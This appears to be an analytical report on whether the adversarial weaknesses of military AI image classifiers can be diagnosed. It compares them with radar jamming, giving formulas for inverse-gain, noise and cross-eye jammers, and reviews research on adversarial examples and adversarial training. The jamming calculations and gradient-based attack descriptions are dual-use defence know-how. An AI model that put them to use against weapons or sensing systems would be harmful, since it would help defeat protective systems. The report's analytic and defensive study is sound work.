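# Can interpretability and failure forensics make the learned vulnerabilities of military AI diagnosable?

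## How did radar engineers know why jamming worked?

Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise vehicles in imagery, sort radio signals and help guide weapons. Much of this software uses neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. These networks can fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and an adversary who discovers such a failure can cause it deliberately. This report uses the term "learned vulnerability" for a weakness that comes from what a model learned and that no designer specified.

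Two lines of work might help engineers understand these weaknesses. Interpretability research studies how a model turns an input into an output, and failure forensics reconstructs what happened in a failure and what caused it. To judge whether either gives military engineers causal knowledge, it helps to look at a case where engineers do have it.

RAND has proposed the American experience of electronic warfare in the Second World War as a reference point for the fragility of military AI. Electronic warfare is the contest over the use of radio waves in war. People who built radar jammers could usually explain why a jammer worked, because other people had designed the mechanism it exploited. Radars had engineered failure modes, meaning ways of failing that follow from a mechanism the designers chose and can describe. Conical scan, a tracking method, is a clearer example than most.

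### Conical scan and the inverse-gain jammer

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the target's distance. Direction is harder to measure, because a radar beam is a few degrees wide and a single echo does not show where in the beam the target lies. A radar that aims guns or guides missiles needs to know the target's direction more precisely than that.

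Conical scan tilts the beam slightly away from the antenna's axis and rotates it around the axis, so that it traces out a cone. Brandenburg (1956), in *A Deception Repeater for Conical-Scan Automatic Tracking Radars*, a US Naval Research Laboratory report, described this as the most prominent angle-tracking system in the automatic radars then in service, with a typical rate of about 30 turns a second. If the target lies exactly on the axis, the beam stays equally far from it throughout the turn and every echo has the same strength. If the target lies a little above the axis, the echo is strongest at the top of the beam's circle and weakest at the bottom, so its strength rises and falls once per turn. The depth of this variation corresponds to how far the target is from the axis, and its timing corresponds to the direction. The radar compares the timing with a reference signal from the rotating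 mechanism, and motors turn the antenna towards the side where the echo peaked until the target is back on the axis and the variation disappears.

All of this depends on the variation coming only from the geometry. A transmitter on the target can break that condition. An inverse-gain jammer is a repeater, which receives the radar's pulses, amplifies them and sends them back. The pulses that reach the target also grow and shrink as the beam goes round, so the repeater can measure the scan directly from them. It then transmits only during the weak part of each turn. For the target above the axis, the true echo still peaks when the beam is at the top, but the stronger repeated pulses come back when the beam is at the bottom. The combined signal therefore peaks at the bottom, and the motors drive the antenna down, away from the target.

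Brandenburg calculated how strong the repeater has to be. Let m be the depth of the echo's variation, from 0 when the target is on the axis to 1 when it has drifted into the first null of the antenna pattern, a direction from which the antenna receives almost nothing. Let k be the strength of the repeated signal divided by that of the echo. During the strong half of the turn the radar receives only the echo, proportional to 1 + m sin ωt, where ω is the rate of rotation. During the weak half the repeater is on, and the radar receives (1 + k)(1 + m sin ωt). The radar's filters pass only the part of this signal that varies at the scan rate. Setting that part to zero gives the value of k at which the repeater exactly cancels the true steering signal:

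k = (4 + πm) / (4 − πm) − 1

Any stronger repeater reverses the steering. The required ratio of repeater strength to echo strength is about 1.3 at m = 0.5 and 7.3 at m = 1. The latter is 8.6 decibels, on a scale where every ten decibels means a factor of ten. So a repeater a little over seven times as strong as the echo should push the target out of the main beam. Brandenburg called the result approximate because the derivation assumes steady conditions, a perfect square wave from the repeater and an ideal detector in the radar.

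In August 1955 the laboratory mounted a repeater on a picket boat in Chesapeake Bay and tested it against a tracking radar on the shore. Beyond 5,000 yards the radar generally lost the boat about two seconds after the repeater came on. Even with manual help it could not find the boat again until the crew switched the repeater off.

### How close before the radar wins?

A noise jammer works more crudely, by drowning the echo. Whether it succeeds depends on the jam-to-signal ratio, J/S, which is the jamming power that enters the radar's receiver divided by the echo power. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Warfare/Radar Handbook* (1990) derives this ratio for an aircraft that carries its own jammer. Leaving out the handbook's allowance for reflections from the ground, the echo power is

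S = P_R G_R² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

and the jamming power is

J = P_J G_J G_R λ² / ((4π)² R²)

Here P_R is the radar's power and G_R the gain of its antenna, meaning how strongly the antenna concentrates energy in one direction. P_J and G_J are the same quantities for the jammer, λ is the wavelength, R is the range, and σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how large it appears to the radar. Dividing one expression by the other removes the wavelength and most of the constants:

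J/S = 4π R² P_J G_J / (P_R G_R σ)

The powers of R matter most. Radar energy spreads out on its way to the target and spreads again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of range. The jammer's signal makes the trip once and weakens with the square. As the aircraft closes in, both signals grow, but the echo grows faster, and at some distance it shows through the noise. Engineers call this the burn-through range. If C is the smallest J/S that still hides the target, then

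R_B = √( C P_R G_R σ / (4π P_J G_J) )

For example, a 100-kilowatt radar with an antenna gain of 1,000 might be looking for an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 square metres, against a jammer whose effective power (P_J times G_J) is 100 watts. If the required ratio is 1, the numerator is 100,000 × 1,000 × 10, or one billion, and the denominator is 4π × 100, or about 1,257. The square root of the quotient is about 890 metres. The radar can detect the aircraft through the noise only within that distance.

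With four times the jammer power, 400 watts, the range falls to about 445 metres. The range is inversely proportional to the square root of the jammer power, so each halving requires four times as much power. Cutting the aircraft's cross-section to a quarter gives the same benefit as quadrupling the jammer power. An engineer could calculate both effects before anyone built either aircraft.

The calculation fits a constant-power jammer whose output falls within the radar's receiving band, but not an inverse-gain repeater. A repeater amplifies the signal that reaches it, so its output rises as the radar gets nearer. The jamming and the echo that the radar receives then grow at the same rate, and J/S stays constant until the amplifier reaches its limit. The USAF Test Pilot School lists a required J/S of 10 to 25 decibels for breaking a conical-scan radar's lock, which means jamming between ten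 and about 300 times as strong as the echo.

### Monopulse, and what still got past it

Radar and missile designers understood the weakness before they removed it. Hyatt, in *Fleet Air Defense*, a 1992 history of countermeasures work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, recalls that missile designers first added separate pieces of logic, each meant to defeat one pattern of jamming. The effort failed, and many of the fixes created new problems. The guidance still relied on how the received signal changed over time, which a jammer could alter in many ways, such as varying its signal's strength at close to the radar's scan rate or blinking on and off at a rate that drove the receiver in and out of overload.

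A monopulse radar measures a target's angle from a single pulse. Its antenna forms several beams at once, generally four, each pointing in a slightly different direction, and the radar compares how the pulse appears in each. If the target is above the axis, the upper beams receive more of the pulse than the lower ones. The radar divides the difference between the beams by their sum to get the angle. A jammer that doubles its power doubles both the difference and the sum, so their ratio does not change. The radar also has no scan for a jammer to imitate. *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for Navy test pilots, states that a jammer that relies on signals synchronised with the scan cannot deceive such a radar about the target's angle.

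The laboratory fitted monopulse guidance to the Navy's Talos anti-aircraft missile in the 1960s. Navy testers then spent several years trying to defeat it with jamming equipment designed using detailed knowledge of the missile, mostly at the settings that strained it hardest. According to Hyatt, Talos came closer to its targets when the targets jammed it than when they did not, because a jammer gave the missile a strong signal to home on. This is the developer's own account. Hyatt adds that monopulse was not enough by itself, and that the rest of the guidance design had to follow several other principles.

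A technique called cross-eye jamming does work against monopulse. The target carries two antennas some distance apart, for example on its wingtips, and sends the radar's signal back from both at nearly equal strength but in opposite phase, so that the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other. The combined wave reaches the radar with its front tilted, as though it had come from somewhere else. Natural reflections from different parts of an aircraft sometimes do this by accident, an effect that radar engineers call glint. du Plessis (2010), in *A Comprehensive Investigation of Retrodirective Cross-Eye Jamming*, gives the usual formula for how far the false position moves from the midpoint of the two antennas, as a multiple of half the distance between them:

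G_C = (1 − a²) / (1 + a² + 2a cos φ)

Here, a is the strength of one signal relative to the other, and φ is their phase difference. With a = 0.9 and a phase difference of 180 degrees, G_C is 19. Two antennas ten metres apart, side-on to the radar, would then shift the apparent target by 95 metres. If the phase is wrong by ten degrees, G_C drops to about 5 and the shift to about 25 metres. Engineers knew of the idea in the 1950s, but because of this sensitivity they built practical systems only much later, once digital equipment could hold the phase difference steady.

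Cross-eye jamming is a problem for monopulse radar, but the failure follows from the radar's design, and an engineer can analyse it on paper. The original analysis, borrowed from the study of glint, ignored the width of the radar's antenna. This causes the largest errors when the jammer's two signals are close to 180 degrees out of phase, which is how a cross-eye jammer operates. Du Plessis worked out a fuller analysis, tested it in the laboratory, and found that the older theory understated the jammer's effect at short range. The new analysis also showed that the most practical form of the jammer has no effect on radars that transmit and receive through the same beam, including some conical-scan radars, although specialists had widely believed it would work on every radar. The published explanation had been partly wrong for decades, but its assumptions were written out as equations, so du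 Plessis could find the faulty one and replace it.

Jammer designers were also limited because they usually lacked the drawings that a radar's owner had. Masters lists what reconnaissance had to establish about an enemy radar, including its frequency, polarisation, scanning pattern, pulse rate and method of tracking in angle, and warns that deception jamming needs this information in detail and up to date. Noise jamming needs little beyond the radar's location and frequency. Some radars kept the transmitted beam still and scanned only with the receiving antenna, so a repeater on the target could not detect the scan. Defenders had the same problem with new jammers. They designed a remedy after seeing the jammer and fielded it late, which Hyatt calls "shooting behind the rabbit". The laboratory responded by assuming from the start of a design that the enemy would know how the system worked.

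### What changes when the mechanism is learned

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, become the input to the next layer, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "truck" or "tank".

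The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs a labelled photograph through the network and measures how far the scores are from the right answer, which is called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the training procedure, but not the individual weights, of which a large network has billions.

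The owner of a neural network can read every weight, and every activation for any given input, which is similar to having a complete set of drawings. However, m and k in Brandenburg's equation each stand for something an engineer can point to. A weight deep inside a network doesn't come with such a meaning, and no document records what it is for.

An attacker can fool a network with the same mathematics used to train it, by holding the weights fixed and computing the gradient for the pixels instead. This gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. Changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss often produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose to make the model err. Frequently, a person would not notice the change or be misled by it. CNA (2020), an American defence research organisation, described the same fragility in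 systems that handle text and sound. Researchers still disagree about why such small changes have such large effects.

The attacker does not need to settle that disagreement. Whoever invented the inverse-gain jammer had to understand conical scan first, but an attacker can use gradients to build a working attack on a neural network without understanding why it works. Afterwards, neither the attacker nor the victim may be able to say what the attack exploited.

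The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on adversarial examples made against it. In each round, a program searches for the alteration to each training example, no larger than a chosen limit ε, that most increases the model's loss, measured against the correct label. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss on the altered examples. If this succeeds, the model is robust, meaning that it keeps its accuracy under a stated class of altered inputs. The training does not cover alterations larger than ε or of other kinds.

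What an attacker or defender can do depends on how much access they have to the system. White-box access to a model means having its weights and activations, and therefore its gradients. Without it, a person can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The testers who attacked Talos with detailed knowledge of its guidance had something close to white-box access. An army that buys a model from a supplier who keeps the weights secret has less access than those testers had.

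### Four tests for a diagnosable weakness

A doctor who can name a disease but cannot say how it will develop, treat it or judge how far it has spread has only part of a diagnosis. The same goes for engineers and weaknesses. In what follows, a weakness counts as diagnosable if engineers can do four things:

1. Locate the cause. They can point to the part or computation that produces the failure, and the failure changes when they change that part.
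2. Predict new failures. From the cause, they can work out in advance other conditions under which the system will fail.
3. Repair it. They can remove or weaken the cause without wrecking the system's ordinary performance.
4. Bound what remains. They can state the conditions under which the repaired system is safe from this weakness and those under which it is not.

These tests were made for this comparison and are not an established military or scientific standard. Someone else might reasonably design them differently. Conical scan is a useful first case because it does well on them, though not perfectly.

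Radar engineers knew why jamming worked because they could alter or remove the suspected cause and see what happened. The radar determined a target's direction from changes in signal strength over time, and a transmitter on the target could control those changes. Reversing the changes reversed the antenna's motion, and a radar design that did not use them did not have the weakness. These results are better evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

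Some predictions were correct. The radar's filters passed only signals within about one cycle per second of the scan rate, so someone jamming the radar without knowing the rate should have had to match it almost exactly. During the boat trials, the Navy's engineers swept a jamming signal slowly through the likely frequencies. The signal had little effect until it came within about one cycle per second of the scan rate, and then the antenna swung erratically around the boat.

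Other results fitted the theory less well. At ranges under 5,000 yards the radar often held on to the boat, although the repeated signal was some 160 times as strong as the echo and the theory required only about seven. Brandenburg thought the cause was probably the weaker side beams that every antenna has. There the direction of the error is reversed, so the repeater would push the antenna back towards the target. When the laboratory moved the repeater to a jet fighter, the radar lost the aircraft in only about half of the runs in which it had first locked on, though errors of three to five degrees were easy to produce. Brandenburg offered these explanations after seeing the results, and the laboratory had not yet measured how the effect varied with the strength of the repeater. Designers were also slow to see how countermeasures combine. Hyatt describes jamming that was harmless on its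 own but made a missile's guidance sluggish enough for a sharp manoeuvre to defeat it. The laboratory used that combination against North Vietnam's air defence missiles and, by Hyatt's account, cut their effectiveness almost to nothing.

The repair worked, but it took decades, even though engineers knew precisely what was wrong. Researchers had designed monopulse-style guidance for Talos in the 1940s, but one of the designs needed 98 vacuum tubes, and the laboratory chose a simpler scanning system that would fit inside the missile. Solid-state electronics made the better design practical in the early 1960s, but the fleet's existing fire-control radars did not all have monopulse until the mid-1980s.

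The bounds held for the attacks engineers had in mind. Hyatt wrote in 1992 that no known variation in a jammer's strength, frequency or phase would have defeated the Talos guidance, while du Plessis counts cross-eye jamming among the few techniques effective against monopulse. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what one transmitter can do to its own signal. Cross-eye jamming is a different class of attack because it uses two transmitters and changes the shape of the wave in space. Decoys are another, since a missile that measures every angle correctly can still fly towards the wrong object.

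## What causes a neural network to be fooled?

Radar engineers could name the mechanism that an inverse-gain jammer exploited. Researchers have proposed mechanisms for adversarial examples for more than a decade, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still found no consensus. One proposal suggests that the cause lies in the arithmetic of adding up many inputs, another in the patterns in the training data, and a third in the way a network packs what it has learned into limited space, so an engineer would look in a different place under each.

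### Many tiny changes that add up

The simplest explanation starts with a linear model, whose score is a single weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way. If there are n inputs and their weights have an average size of m, the score moves by

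shift = ε × m × n

If a model's weights average 0.01 in size and every pixel in a 10,000-pixel grey image changes by 0.01, or one per cent of the range from black to white, each pixel shifts the score by only 0.0001 on average. When all the shifts are in the same direction, they add up to 1. If the model labels an image "tank" whenever the score is above zero, a downward shift of 1 reverses every "tank" decision with a score below 1. With a million pixels, the shift would be 100. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its shifts mostly cancel. In the 10,000-pixel image, noise would typically shift the score by about 0.01 if all the weights were equal in size.

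*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this is also the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. A network is not linear overall, but designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. An attacker can therefore use the gradient in place of the weights, and should need only one step of size ε per pixel. In a test on handwritten digits, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large (a quarter of the brightness range), though people could still read the digits. A single straight step should not work so reliably if the network's output curved sharply over short distances.

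The argument also helps explain why attacks transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained for the same task may all resemble the same linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing their network with a simple linear classifier. When both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the comparison was with a much less linear type of network. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes.

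Later work raised further objections to the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the boundary between two classes is often tilted so that it lies close to the training images in directions along which those images hardly vary. Small steps in such a direction cross the boundary, and training does little to move it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. Many networks consist of flat pieces, and the output is exactly linear within each piece, so the linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same piece. They did not, and a line in the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result certainly rules out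 the strict version, but a line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same, so the looser claim that small changes mostly add up may still hold.

The linear account is too general to help much with diagnosis. It explains why a network with many inputs is likely to have adversarial examples, and roughly why they are small, but it applies to nearly every network in use and does not distinguish one network's weakness from another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several less linear models as a remedy, and those that resisted the attack could not fit their training data well.

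### Real patterns that people do not see

Training a network to tell dogs from cats rewards any clue that predicts the label, not only ears and tails. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain many clues that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. They called these clues non-robust features. Formally, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

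To test the idea, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat" even though it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested that network on normal photographs with correct labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat".

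| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The percentages are accuracy on normal photographs. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet uses larger photographs.

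The second network never saw a correctly labelled dog during training. Under the fixed rule, the features a person could see in the pictures were paired with the wrong labels, so a network that relied on them should have done worse than guessing. The useful information must have come from the alterations. This is good evidence because Ilyas and colleagues controlled what the training set contained, rather than only observing a correlation. The experiment shows that at least some adversarial perturbations carry real information about the class.

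The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples contain useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite two results that limit their claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Gabriel Goh found that in the random-label version, a little of the accuracy comes from ordinary visible features that leak through, although leakage does not explain the fixed-rule result well.

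In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how real non-robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues had trained their networks only on labelled pictures. Li and colleagues also used three methods that learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, and divided that accuracy by what the same method achieved on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training.

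Li and colleagues also cast doubt on a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues made a training set containing mainly robust features and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Li and colleagues repeated this with stronger attacks, they found little robustness. With one of the label-free methods, accuracy under attack was 0.23%. Removing non-robust features from the training data may therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

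Adversarial perturbations contain some features that people can recognise, although a perturbation made against a single network usually looks like static. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the static hid recognisable shapes and that averaging would reveal them. For each of 200 photographs, they computed perturbations against 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged all 2,700. The results often looked like a faint negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. People shown only the averaged perturbation picked the right class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

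Menn and colleagues then separated the part of each perturbation that fell on the object from the part that fell on the background. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The object part alone cut this to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, and the background part alone only to between 61% and 69%. The recognisable part of the perturbation therefore causes much of the drop in accuracy, though the researchers do not rule out other causes. An engineer with one fielded model would have trouble using this finding, because an image classifier trying to name the object from single-network perturbations did no better than chance. Averaging perturbations across 270 networks makes shapes appear, but these show what the networks have in common and may not reveal what is peculiar to the engineer's model.

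If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a learned vulnerability is caused by a statistical regularity in the training data that people may have no word for. A classifier of military vehicles might rely on a faint texture that separates the tanks from the trucks in its training photographs. An engineer could show that such a regularity exists without being able to describe it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Repair also has a drawback, because it means training the network to ignore evidence that helps it classify correctly.

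### More features than dimensions

The activations of a layer with two units can be drawn as a point on a plane. If the layer has to record only two features, it can give each its own axis, and the features do not interfere with each other. If it has to record five, it can give each a direction 72 degrees from the next. Later parts of the network read how strongly a feature is present by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction.

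The directions overlap, so the readings interfere. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1, but each of its two neighbours also has a reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). The network can filter out these false readings by ignoring any below, say, 0.4. This works as long as features seldom appear together. An attacker can defeat it by switching on both neighbours of A when A is absent. Together they produce a reading of 0.62 for A, which passes the threshold, and the network responds as if A were present.

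Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. For a feature j with direction v_j and strength a_j, the general formula for the reading is

reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

where the sum runs over all the other features i. The second term is the interference. In a layer with thousands of units each overlap can be very small, but an attacker can make a great many of them point the same way, much as in the example with 10,000 pixels.

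In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. In the version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, it takes a layer's activations x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)
x′ = W_dec z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is longer than x, and each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature. Each column of the matrix W_dec is that feature's direction, so x′ is an attempt to rebuild the activations from the features. Training chooses the matrices and the offset b to minimise

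‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, so that most of its entries are zero for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a short list of active features, which may or may not be the ones the network uses.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability. They began with toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. They could measure superposition exactly because the features are known, and control it because these networks pack in more features when each feature appears less often. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared from always to a tenth of the time. Small attacks did more damage as superposition rose, except for a dip where the features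 paired off in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then tried the reverse. Adversarial training of the toy networks reduced superposition, and in the pair they examined closely, the average interference was about half as large in the robust network. Changing either superposition or robustness therefore changed the other. Making features rarer also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they saw, not create it. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as the amount of superposition.

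Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. They compared versions trained with different strengths of adversarial training and found that sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition. They also counted the autoencoder's active features. At the network's last stage, an attack that took many small steps raised the average count 2.8-fold, from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it by only 2%.

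These experiments also used adversarial training as an intervention, but they did not measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis say they could think of no other reason for the better reconstructions. However, adversarial training may simplify the activations in some other way, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed as a result, so they could not say how much of the network's vulnerability superposition explains.

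Bereska and colleagues soon reported results that fit poorly with this. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated a layer's effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread among them. If adversarial training works by relieving superposition, that number should fall. It fell by up to 60% for hard tasks and small networks, but rose for easy tasks and large networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many, and the network still became more robust. They acknowledge that their evidence on what causes robustness is correlational, and their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings. The two teams also used different images and measures. Still, reduced superposition does not accompany greater robustness as a general rule outside the toy networks.

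### Predicting attacks from the geometry

If interference is what an attack exploits, then someone who knows the directions should be able to work out the attack in advance. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried this, first on an artificial task. Each input held separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the network had to name the class with the most evidence after squeezing everything through a narrow layer. The formula they derived for the best perturbation, when an attacker wants to turn class j into class k, is

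δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

W_e is the matrix of weights leading into the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. In words, each input should change in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with the difference between the two class directions, even if the input is unrelated to either class.

They compared this with perturbations that a standard attack program found by following gradients. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the agreement was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. A program that follows gradients should come close to the formula with or without superposition, because in a linear network like this one the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

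In a more informative control experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It stored each class separately, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adding superposition was therefore enough to create the vulnerability in this setting, but they do not claim that superposition is necessary in general.

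They also predicted when attacks would transfer. When the features in the data were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

The predictions were less accurate for real pictures. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the last layer of an image classifier. Using only the last layer's weights, they predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. One attack that made the classifier mistake a truck for a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions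 and 0.16 when it had ten. However, the two-dimensional version would be too inaccurate to field, because it classified only 58.7% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional version.

A network without a narrow layer can also crowd its features. When a common training setting that keeps weights small was turned up far enough in such a network, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These tests show that attacks on image classifiers can follow the pattern of interference, but not that the attacks would have failed without it.

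### Can all of these explanations be true?

The three accounts are mostly compatible. The linear account explains how small changes can have a large effect when they line up in a harmful direction, and the other two are about where the harmful directions come from. Stevinson and colleagues present their work as a refinement of the linear account, and Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause.

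The second and third accounts disagree about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to how the feature varies in the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. This matters for repair because a network with more room for features might be safer if crowding is the problem, but could learn the same brittle patterns if the problem is the data. The existing experiments do not settle the disagreement, because the artificial task contained no brittle patterns and Ilyas and colleagues did not vary how their networks stored features. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that perturbations carry mixtures of useful features that interfere, which would explain why a network can learn from mislabelled pictures.

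Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, but real pictures of one class effectively vary in only 10 to 20 independent ways. In an ordinary network, the set of confident "cats" extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most of its members looked like noise. A set that large passes close to every picture, so a small change to any picture of a dog is enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust network's set extended in around 250 directions. This is a correlation, and the set's size may describe the vulnerability more than cause it. Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on particular brittle features cannot explain why the whole set shrinks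 in more robust networks.

Following the gradient finds failures one at a time without showing what they have in common. Predicting a specific new failure from its cause is harder. The linear account and the geometry of Salvatore and colleagues predict that failures exist nearly everywhere. The non-robust-feature account implies that models trained on the same data in the same way will probably share them. This matters if two suppliers started from the same public photographs.

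Only the superposition account has so far yielded predictions about particular attacks. An engineer could try to work out from a classifier's final weights which unrelated classes an attack on "truck" would disturb, and whether an attack on one model should work on a related one. The supporting experiments used small digital images with known labels, and the predictions worked best when the final layers were badly crowded. These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of paint, camouflage netting or a change of viewing angle. Radar engineers could work out from a radar's design how closely a jammer had to match its scan rate, but none of these experiments provides a comparable figure for a full-sized image classifier.

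## Are adversarially trained models easier to understand?

Engineers use adversarial training to make a model harder to fool. Around 2018, researchers began to report that it also seemed to make models easier for people to understand. If so, an army that trained its image classifiers this way would also gain some insight into their remaining weaknesses. In their 2020 review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues noted that much research already relied on this idea, although it still needed confirmation.

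"Easier to understand" can mean that a model's gradients look clearer, that people find its internal units easier to interpret, or that engineers can better explain its failures. Researchers have often treated these claims as one. Most of the evidence concerns gradients, but diagnosis depends on explaining failures.

### The training objective

Adversarial training alternates between finding the most damaging change to each image and adjusting the weights to withstand it. Written as a single objective, this is

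min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, x is a training image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the training examples. The change to the image is δ, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than ε. Finding the worst δ exactly is hard, so programs usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and pulls the image back inside the limit if the step went too far. With seven steps, the program must do seven extra gradient calculations every time it uses an image, which makes training slow.

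*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to show how adversarial training affects the features a model relies on. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature has an average of η times the class, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1, so it is mostly noise.

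With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, one weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging them all cancels the noise, and a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker allowed to change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same classifier right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

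In a linear model, simple algebra shows why adversarial training prefers the strong feature. Suppose a feature has an average value of μ in the direction of the correct class, and the model gives it a positive weight w. On average the feature moves the score towards the right answer by wμ, and the attacker can move it back by wε. The remainder is

w(μ − ε)

so the weight helps only if μ is larger than ε. In the example, μ is 0.03 for each weak feature and 0.9 for the strong one, and ε is 0.06. Training against the attack therefore pushes the weights of the weak features towards zero.

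Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens. Only the ordinary version gave weight to weakly predictive pixels. When they left those pixels out of the data, ordinary training also produced a robust classifier. This is good evidence that the weakly predictive pixels caused the vulnerability, at least in a model this simple.

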